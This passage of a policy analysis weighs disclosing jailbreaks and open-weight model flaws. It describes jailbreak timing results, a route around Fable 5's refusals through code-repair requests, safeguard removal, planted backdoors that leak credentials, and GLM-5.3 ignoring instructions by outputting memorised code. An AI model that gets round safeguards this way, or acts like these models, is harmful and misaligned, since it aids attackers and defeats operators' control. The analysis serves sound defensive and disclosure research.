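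Test results also depend on who does the testing. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The blogger Willison noted in 2026 that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos. This claim is weaker evidence of the model's security if few people had access to it, and Anthropic had initially restricted access to a small group.

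### How long experts need to find a new one

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the safeguards of leading models by attacking them. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also compared attempts to get past the biological misuse safeguards of two models released six months apart. An expert broke the older model in 10 minutes using an attack that was already public. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

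This progress was very uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Xander Davies, AISI, 2025) describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Jailbreak times for recent models from different developers ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. AISI found that models sometimes answered malicious requests without any jailbreak.

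AISI attributes the improvement mainly to developers' work on safeguards. In data from a public competition, differences in general capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. If that is right, when a model can be jailbroken in 10 minutes, the reason may be its developer's priorities more than any theoretical limit.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the most recent of these timings, the six hours AISI needed to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

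OpenAI's safety document for the next model, *GPT-5.6*, reports that the company spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by specialised chips) searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, mitigates it and tests again. Penligent, a security vendor, says the same document records that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. By this second-hand account, OpenAI mitigated the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

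Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who the experts are and what they already know, and six hours for cyberattacks can't be compared directly with seven for biology. Automation may make it even less informative. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Davies also says that his team has developed more sophisticated attacks every time defenders have made progress. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its own testers, but a published technique could remove that difference.

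### How long published jailbreaks keep working

Knowing how long published jailbreaks keep working, and whether they also work on other developers' models, would help people decide whether to publish new ones. The evidence on both is thin and mostly indirect. A good study would run a dated collection of published jailbreaks against each major model every month, recording which ones stopped working and when. The results would be hard to interpret because developers often change hosted models without announcing it.

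Some public techniques clearly last long enough to be useful. AISI's 10-minute attack was one, and in late 2025 the institute still found that basic, widely accessible jailbreaks worked on some very recent systems. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe more recent research by one of them, in which combining simple techniques that anyone could look up produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of four leading models. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a research training programme, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

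The same research reported no such result for the other two models, which suggests that persistence varies by developer. AISI's seven-hour case also suggests this, because its expert had to invent an attack.

There is also some evidence that jailbreak techniques transfer between models. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, five of the six strategies worked at least sometimes on all three models, which came from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. The sixth never worked on GPT-4o. Because the researchers ran each strategy separately against each model, the results show that techniques transferred in 2024 but provide little evidence about whether a prompt that worked on one model would work on another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave treat transfer between developers as a practical problem, but they don't measure how often it happens.

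### What a fix costs

A developer could block nearly every jailbreak by refusing nearly every request. Glukhov and colleagues describe a less extreme approach, in which a model can return only pre-approved answers. This would make filtering easy but the model much less useful. Most real fixes involve a milder form of the same trade-off, because a filter broad enough to catch new jailbreak variants will also block some innocent requests that resemble them.

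Sharma and colleagues' practical version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million requests, though the increase was not statistically significant in their sample of 5,000 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Cunningham and colleagues' final version refused 0.05% of requests, or 500 per million, and its computing overhead was about 3.5% of the earlier design's. The new design doesn't account for all of the fall in refusals, since their own copy of the earlier design refused only 0.073%.

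Even a low refusal rate mostly affects innocent people if real attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 genuinely seeks help with a weapon. A filter that refuses 0.05% of requests would refuse 50 of every 100,000, and at least 49 of those would not be attacks. These refusals are also unlikely to be spread evenly across users. Cunningham and colleagues found that the low-compute first stage of their system, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did. An average over all users can therefore hide a considerable nuisance for chemists and biologists.

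The trade-off is worse in some subjects than in others. AISI suggests that misuse is easier to block where few people have a legitimate reason to ask. Few people need help making a nerve agent, but many need help finding security holes in software so they can defend it. OpenAI kept broad access to GPT-5.6's cyber capabilities so that defenders could use them. A cyber jailbreak may therefore go unfixed partly because fixing it would take away capabilities that defenders need.

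### The dispute over whether fixes need long-term work

Google doesn't accept reports of jailbreaks through its vulnerability disclosure programme. In a statement that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote, the company argues that such a programme is the wrong solution because fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It asks people to use the feedback tools in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found nowhere to describe a jailbreak method rather than a bad answer, and no guarantee that anyone would act on a report.

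They also deny that the fixes need long-term work. They argue that a developer that learns of a jailbreak can usually fix it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Peng and colleagues' results support this point, as does OpenAI's practice of mitigating and retesting reported attacks.

Google has a good case if it means models' general susceptibility to jailbreaks. Wolf and colleagues' theorem, the NCSC's warning and AISI's unbroken record of successful jailbreaks all suggest that this has no quick fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have the better case on families of jailbreaks. A developer most needs to know which attacks currently work when the underlying weakness will last, so it would be odd to refuse reports of particular jailbreaks for that reason. "Usually implement a fix" is still generous if similar attacks work after the fix.

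A private report also fixes nothing if nobody acts on it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. A public notice that the company had not replied might have forced it to act without revealing the method.

### What publishing the technique would change

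If a developer can block only the reported prompt, there is little reason to publish its text. The developer can get the text from a private report, and users need only a warning. Attackers could use the published text immediately and adapt it once it stopped working. If attackers would otherwise have been slow to find the prompt, blocking it would probably reduce exposure by much less than the two-thirds needed to justify publication in the exposure model.

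Publishing the technique makes more sense if developers can block the whole family of related jailbreaks. It would reach every developer whose model might be affected, including those that ignore private reports, and a few examples may be enough to build a filter. But attackers can try again, so the 93.6% reduction in attack success that Peng and colleagues report doesn't reduce exposure by the same amount, and it may not pass the two-thirds test. Private notice to all the affected developers would give them the same examples without giving them to attackers, so publishing is most useful where a developer won't act on private notice, or where nobody knows which developers are affected.

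Publishing a jailbreak helps attackers more when the model is well defended. If public techniques already break a model in 10 minutes, another one saves an attacker very little time. If a new jailbreak takes a specialist seven hours or more, publishing it could give that work to people who couldn't have done it themselves. The case for withholding a technique is therefore strongest for the best-defended models and the most dangerous subjects, at least until the developer has blocked that family of attacks. Cunningham and colleagues did roughly this, waiting to describe the two classes of attack on their earlier design until the paper that introduced its replacement.

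No disclosure will remove models' general susceptibility to jailbreaks, and attackers already know about it. Publishing measurements of it is more useful. AISI has published how long its experts took to jailbreak models, which subjects they tested and whether a public attack was enough, without giving instructions. If robustness depends mainly on developers' effort, publishing such figures could put pressure on them to improve, especially if the models were named. Details of a jailbreak technique would mostly help researchers working on better defences, and developers could share those details with them privately.

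For prompt injection, knowing that the weakness exists is enough for the most important precaution, which is to restrict what the assistant can do.

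## Released model weights: why a fix does not reach the copies that matter

The developer of a hosted model can switch it off for everyone. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. According to Khawam (2026), *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have switched the models off for everyone.

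### What happens after release

Developers often publish weights on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Downloaded copies can run without any contact with the developer. Some people compress the model to run on cheaper hardware, retrain it for a particular job or merge it with another model. They then upload the results, which other people download and alter in turn. The person or organisation running a copy (the operator) may therefore have a model that several strangers have changed since its release.

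A developer that publishes corrected weights usually doesn't know whom to tell. The correction also doesn't carry over to altered versions, because the people who made them would have to repeat their work on the new weights. Deleting the original files from the platform stops some new downloads, but all existing copies keep working.

Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model, so resistance to jailbreaks matters much less than it does for hosted models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. It added that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

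### Flaws that harm the operator

A fix for released weights protects people only if operators install it, and whether they do depends largely on whom the flaw harms. Some flaws harm the operator, such as a hidden backdoor or a tendency to write insecure code that the operator then uses. An honest operator who learns of such a flaw will want to remove it. Other flaws help an operator harm someone else, and an operator who wants that help will decline any fix.

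A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until the model encounters a particular trigger. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The researchers then ran the model inside a coding tool, where it disclosed a project's credentials when the trigger appeared. They warned operators that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a backdoor.

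Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor called BadEngram in the built-in memory that some newer models use to recall what they learned in training. In one experiment, they changed only about 0.02% of the model's parameters. Because the researchers made this backdoor themselves, their work shows that an attacker could plant one by changing very little of a model, but not how many such backdoors are in circulation.

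In a joint paper on managing the risks of open-weight models, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to check where a model came from before testing how it behaves. A cryptographic signature can confirm that an organisation received the file the developer published. If a model has no signature, the companies recommend recording its integrity as an open risk. Behavioural tests are a poor substitute, because a tester who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger may never activate it.

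A valid signature doesn't protect against a backdoor that was already in the file when the developer signed it. Researchers at the security company F5 Labs, writing about Chinese open-weight models, point out that developers usually don't disclose their training data and that nobody can guarantee the integrity of the training process. They also warn that a common file format for models can run hidden code as soon as someone loads the file, and that a platform's scans may miss this code.

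Microsoft and NVIDIA also tell operators to watch for newly reported vulnerabilities and to keep controls they can update faster than the weights, such as filters, access limits and human oversight. Operators can only follow this advice if somebody publishes the reports. A developer who is notified privately can't warn operators it doesn't know about, so a public notice may be the only way to reach them.

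Confidentiality is especially hard to justify for a deliberate backdoor. In the exposure model, silence helps because attackers need time to find a flaw, but whoever planted a backdoor already knows about it. Without a fix, silence therefore leaves operators exposed for the full 24 months of a 24-month period, whatever the rediscovery rate. Publication reduces that exposure if even a few operators replace the file as a result.

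However, the model treats one attacker the same as thousands, so it doesn't account for the danger of publishing the trigger. Publication could let anyone able to send text to an affected system use the backdoor. Operators mainly need to know which files are affected, how to recognise them and where to get a clean copy. Anyone checking old records for signs of an attack would also need the trigger, but the finder could give it to security teams privately.

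### Flaws that help an attacker

Suppose instead that a researcher finds that a released model, with its safeguards removed, is good at breaking into computers. The developer could publish a less capable version, and every honest operator could install it, but the people most likely to misuse the model would keep the old one. In the exposure model, c would be close to zero even if nearly everyone had adopted the fix.

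Publishing an incident can still help some defenders. A company that sells access to the model over the internet can put filters in front of it, a hosting platform can remove altered copies, and the people responsible for likely targets can update their software sooner. None of them can change the copy on an attacker's machine. These defenders need to know what the model can do much more than how someone removed its safeguards.

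Whether anyone has a reason to fix a flaw in an open-weight model, and the control to do it, depends on who runs the model. If a shop builds a customer-service assistant on open weights and a customer jailbreaks it, the shop is harmed, so it has a reason to add a filter. If the customer downloads the same weights and runs them at home, the customer controls that copy and has no reason to fix the flaw. A report about an open-weight model therefore needs to say which kind of deployment it concerns.

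### The GLM-5.3 reports

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws "developed faster than we expected". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had trained the model to find vulnerabilities, so the surprise was presumably how quickly it improved.

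CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. NIST described the model as the most capable open-weight model yet for cybersecurity tasks, about four months behind leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, which Anthropic published on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model could build complete attacks on its own and that its weak safeguards significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors.

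The table combines Anthropic's results with Z.ai's own scores, which Baptista and Chen reported in August, and with tests by Irregular, an AI security firm. Nobody had independently verified Z.ai's scores when it published them.

| Test | Who ran it | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding known software flaws (CyberGym) | Z.ai | 84.5% | Claude Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
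| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | Z.ai | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
| Complete attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Taking full control of a program (Anthropic's own benchmark) | Anthropic | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | Irregular | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a similar test |

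How close GLM-5.3 looks to the best closed models depends on the test and the comparison model. In Anthropic's tests, its results are so close to Mythos Preview's that the differences could easily be chance, but Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier. In Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 is well behind the newer Mythos 5 at turning flaws into attacks. Z.ai's 54.4% on ExploitBench can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 50 successes in 410 attempts (12%), presumably because Anthropic counted only complete attacks.

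Anthropic also had researchers work alongside the model. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes a session in which GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on a computer when its user visited a malicious page. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash received public information about two known flaws, including one recently disclosed in Chrome. It built a working attack from them with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computation, at a cost of $20.40. People who delay a browser update now have less time before an attacker can exploit the published flaw.

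Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. When nobody tried to get around the safeguards, the official version refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. After Anthropic altered the weights, GLM-5.3 refused only 6% of requests in one set of tests and none in another. Z.ai's safeguards would therefore stop somebody who just asked for help with an attack, but not somebody prepared to make a modest effort to bypass them.

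Tom's Hardware argues that the cost of running GLM-5.3 may be the biggest obstacle to misuse. The weights alone need 306 GB of graphics memory. The article estimates that renting eight suitable processors would cost about $30 an hour, and that generating 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) would take 11.5 days and cost $8,422. That price would deter many casual attackers, but the estimate assumes the processors handle only one stream of text at a time. Operators normally run many at once, which makes each much cheaper.

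Anthropic estimated that removing the safeguards from the Flash version costs $4,400. If one person pays this and uploads the result, no one else has to. Hardware costs may therefore keep most people from running the largest version at home, but they are less likely to keep the safeguards in place.

### What readers could do with the reports

An attacker who read Anthropic's report would learn that GLM-5.3 was worth downloading and that its safeguards were weak. Z.ai had already advertised the model's capabilities, and CAISI had already said that people who host open-weight models can get around their safeguards. Anthropic also described the kinds of technique it had used, which a warning did not require. At least one of these was already public, since it builds on research that Andrew Arditi and colleagues published in 2024, and others have since made tools that automate it.

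Defenders could do more with the information. It gave software maintainers a reason to fix flaws sooner, and companies offering GLM-5.3 as a service a reason to add their own filters. Governments could compare the model with those they already worried about. These measures depended on the capability results and the general finding that the safeguards were weak. Z.ai might have used the details to improve its next model, but Anthropic could have sent them to Z.ai privately.

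Keeping the whole report confidential would have protected few people, because the weights had been public for weeks and delaying publication would not have led to a fix for the copies already downloaded.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest. It sells access to closed models, competes with cheaper open ones and, according to Tom's Hardware, is considering going public. The article suggests that the report could reflect closed developers' hostility to open-weight models that are taking their business, though it calls this speculation. CAISI, Irregular and Z.ai itself all support the claim that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic's word. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, but Z.ai had no obvious reason to support a case against its own release.

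Anthropic's comparison with its own products deserves more caution. Fasano and colleagues say that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models in their tests, which is plausible because outsiders can't alter a closed model's weights. But Anthropic sells those models and ran the comparison itself, and AISI's experts have found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 found both kinds of flaw in one model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of the offensive tasks, which helps attackers. In separate tests, it repeatedly output code memorised from training to reach the right answer, even though researchers had told it not to. A company that gives the model access to its systems could be harmed if it ignored instructions there in a similar way. Irregular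 advises organisations to test how reliably such a model follows restrictions before giving it more autonomy. Honest operators can act on this advice immediately, while attackers gain very little from learning that the model sometimes ignores instructions.

### How far takedown works

Hosting platforms have more control than developers over where altered models are easy to find. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. The count gives a sense of how common the practice is, but not of how many of these models are dangerous, since many may be too weak to help with a serious attack and some may be near-duplicates.

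Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October, the platform removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had explicitly marketed for offensive cyber use. In November, the same person was still offering another version without the model's safeguards, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other uploaders were still advertising models for offensive security. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and left others.

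A model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for crime. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, says it turns a model into "an answering machine". Security testers, for example, need help with requests that a safeguard might refuse. Hugging Face can more easily enforce a rule against models marketed for attacks, but an uploader can get around it by changing the description without changing the model.

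Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and letting everyone download a model with the safeguards already removed. This seems right for people with little skill, who may not know where else to look. It is much less persuasive for a capable group, which can keep its own copy or get one elsewhere. Judging whether takedowns work would require knowing how many people give up after a removal, which can't be inferred from a count of hosted models.

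Anyone who finds a dangerous altered model should therefore report it privately to the hosting platform before anyone publishes the model's name. The platform can act within hours, and a public notice with a link would advertise the model while it was still available. If the platform refuses to act, naming the platform and describing the type of model would put pressure on it without sending readers to the files.

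### What open weights offer defenders

Open weights also help people who investigate flaws. Irregular could test the official version of GLM-5.3 directly, and Anthropic could examine how easy it was to remove the model's safeguards. A copy of the weights doesn't change unless somebody changes it, so another team can repeat a test on the same model months later, which is harder with hosted models. The developer also can't quietly fix a flaw and then deny that it existed.

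Operators also don't depend on the developer for protection. A company that finds a backdoor or a dangerous behavior in its own copy can retrain, restrict or replace it without anyone's permission. The inability to recall released weights also protects honest users from having a model they rely on switched off remotely by a developer or a government, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June.

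Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders secure their systems. A security team can run an open model on its own machines instead of sending confidential evidence to an outside company. After AI agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, the company used open models to investigate. Such uses are a reason to doubt that keeping weights closed always favours defence, but they don't make a fix more likely to reach attackers' copies.

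Microsoft and NVIDIA similarly argue that a system's risk depends on what the model can do, what people use it for and what safeguards surround it, as well as on its openness. For an ordinary business assistant, being able to inspect and modify the model may be worth more than being able to recall it. That tradeoff is harder to judge for a model that can build attacks on its own, because the people harmed by misuse may never have chosen to run it.

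### Making weights harder to misuse

Since nobody can patch every copy of a model after release, some researchers have tried to build safeguards that still work after someone modifies the model. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the underlying knowledge in place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data, so their models never learned much of it.

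Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove knowledge about biological threats, then tried to restore that knowledge by training the models on text about the subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens. They were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by existing methods that developers apply after the initial training. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities from the filtering.

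If filtering dangerous information out of the training data works for larger models, publishing a way to remove a model's refusals would matter much less, because the model would have little dangerous knowledge to reveal. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for instance through a search tool, so an attacker with the right documents could get around part of the protection. The experiment also used fairly small models, and larger ones may be able to work out more of what the filter removed.

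Filtering seems less suitable for preventing cyberattacks. A model needs to understand programming and common mistakes to write secure code, and much of the same knowledge helps it attack insecure code. Another problem is that later training can make a model better at attacks. According to GLM-5.3's model card, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from later training. That training more than doubled its scores on tests of exploiting flaws. Anyone deciding whether to release a model therefore has to consider both what it can already do and what other people could train it to do.

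The safeguards Z.ai used were much less durable than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Kumari reports that Anthropic could weaken GLM-5.3's refusals while the model could still perform most of its normal tasks. An attacker would therefore have lost very little capability by making the model comply.

### Testing before release

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure what capabilities an attacker could add to it. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, researchers acted as a well-equipped attacker and retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a process they call "malicious fine-tuning". They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking challenges.

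The retrained model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" level of risk in both subjects. Compared with existing open-weight models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance what was possible. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original model.

This is a much better test than asking whether the official version refuses dangerous requests, because it assumes that somebody will remove the safeguards. It still depends on how well OpenAI imitated an attacker, and people can apply next year's better training methods to weights released today. Comparing each model with existing open models also lets risk build up gradually. If ten developers each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, the tenth may be much more dangerous than the first, even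 though every release passed the test.

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for further safety testing, according to The Straits Times. Axios reports that it also gave selected security partners early access in controlled environments. Anthropic's later results suggest that this testing did not lead to safeguards that could withstand simple attacks. Two weeks is also very little time to retrain and retest a large model.

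A flaw found before the weights are released can still be fixed completely, because the developer controls every copy. Testers can report it privately, and the developer can retrain the model, remove dangerous material from its training data or decide not to publish the weights. Keeping the flaw confidential does much less harm at this stage than after release, and the embargo can naturally end on the release date. If the developer releases the model without fixing the flaw, testers can at least tell the public what the model can do before anyone downloads it.

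## When the capability is already available elsewhere

The harm a jailbreak can do depends on what attackers could already do without it. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* gives the example of an attacker who gets a model to help flood a website with traffic until the site stops working. Criminals already sell this service, so the attacker gains little unless the model makes the attack better than anything on sale. A jailbreak's capability gain should therefore be measured against the attacker's next best tool.

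If a flaw gives attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, the arguments for publishing an incident and for keeping it secret are both weaker. Publishing may not lead to a useful fix, because changing one model leaves the same help available from others, and secrecy may not keep much from attackers. But the claim that secrecy protects little needs testing, because specialists may have access to a method that most criminals don't know about.

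### Methods that attackers have overlooked

*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, catalogues ways in which true information can cause harm, including the "attention hazard". An attacker has a huge number of possible methods and limited time to try them, so drawing attention to an especially effective one shortens the search, even if every detail of it was already public.

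A press release from FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, gives some evidence of how useful such guidance can be. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes tests of four leading models against more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques. Software combined the techniques at random in 1,000 attacks on each model, and experts guided another 500. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

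On Grok 4.5, the random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks and the expert-guided ones 385. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, they produced 18 and 231. Per attack, the expert-guided attacks produced about 12 times as many jailbreaks as the random ones on Grok and 26 times as many on Gemini. All the ingredients were public, but knowing which ones to combine made the attacks much more successful. A report that listed the successful combinations would give readers that knowledge.

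But random search still worked on both models, so an attacker who could automate the process wouldn't need the experts. Publishing the combinations would mostly help people who lack the skill or patience to automate the search. Neither method found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

FAR.AI also points out that an attacker refused by one model can try another. This limits how much capability an attacker gains by jailbreaking a well-defended model, but only if a less well-defended model is capable enough to do the job.

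The danger of publicising something also depends on how much attention it already has. AI companies and governments regularly announce that models can help with cyberattacks, so criminals learn very little from another general warning. Publicising one neglected method of making a poison would be much worse, even if the method had been in a library for decades. Before publishing something because it is "already public", a researcher should ask whether the people likely to misuse it already know about it.

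### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 centred on capability gain. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few partners for defensive security work. Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding in a phone call with the White House. It remained unclear why Amazon had tested the model or when it first contacted Anthropic.

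Anthropic sent the Amazon paper to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a co-author of the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. She described it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave three Claude models open-source code with known flaws and new code they had planted flaws in. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Kahn points out that the model had to find the flaws before it could repair them, so an attacker might use the same process to find weaknesses.

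The export-control order that led Anthropic to switch off both models arrived by letter on the afternoon of 12 June. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter didn't explain the national security concern in any detail, and officials had described the evidence only verbally.

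According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the administration reportedly reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. Anthropic replied that there was little to gain from jailbreaking it. In its 12 June statement, the company said the technique had identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

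Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also acknowledges that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned. Every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

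Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to stop the technique, and says it does so in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The announcement gives no figure for these false positives, so readers can't weigh this drawback against the benefit of the fix.

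The fix may have had little benefit. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's tests are right, the fix made Fable 5 less useful to programmers without taking the capability away from attackers. Even a worldwide shutdown of Fable 5 had the same limitation, because nobody could recall Kimi K2.7.

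### What others confirmed

Much of this account comes from Anthropic, which wanted to sell the model again. The table separates the company's claims from evidence from others.

| Claim | Anthropic's basis for it | Evidence from others |
|---|---|---|
| The government ordered the suspension | The letter it received | A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg |
| The technique unlocked only routine defensive work | Its review of Amazon's report | Moussouris read the paper and agreed |
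| Less capable models could find the same flaws | Its own tests | About 100 security professionals made a similar claim in an open letter, mostly without having read the paper |
| The new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts | Its own figure | The government approved the model's return, but that doesn't confirm the figure |
| Testers had found no universal jailbreak | Its own and outside testing | FAR.AI's search in July found none |

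Moussouris has long experience in the field and staked her reputation on her assessment, but Anthropic chose her as a reviewer. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. His statement supports the claim that officials were satisfied, but it is not evidence for the 99% figure.

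The comparison with other models matters most because Anthropic's case depended on it. Outside evidence makes the comparison plausible. In April, Vidoc Security used public models to reproduce, or at least make progress on, several of the flaws that Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview had found. But those flaws were different from the ones at issue here, and Vidoc sells security services. A direct check would have meant giving the same code to the same models and publishing the results.

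Even if weaker models matched Fable 5 in a check of this kind, they might fall far behind it on harder tasks. Amazon's researchers gave the models code that the researchers knew contained flaws, and finding those flaws is easier than searching an unfamiliar program that may contain none. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but this describes what Amazon's researchers obtained, and a more determined attacker might have obtained more. That possibility is the best argument for the government's caution, but without a published analysis from the government, outsiders could not judge whether officials had any evidence for it.

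Secrecy made this dispute harder to settle. At the time, Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. Her fellow signatories were arguing about a document they hadn't seen. Fortune had published the technique's central idea in a headline by 15 June, before Anthropic announced a fix. The public therefore had the method but not the evidence to judge how dangerous it was. Publishing the test results for each model would have been more useful and would have told attackers little, apart from which other models could do the same work.

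Moussouris argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence, because programmers need to ask for repairs and tests. Anthropic's classifier can detect the reported technique, but it also blocks some of the ordinary work she wanted to protect, so it doesn't really prove her wrong.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

On 12 June, Anthropic warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, developers could hardly release any new models. In July, it published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a four-axis scale for distinguishing serious jailbreaks from minor ones. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes CJS as modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

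| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and types of attack it works for | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many attempts | It works almost at once |
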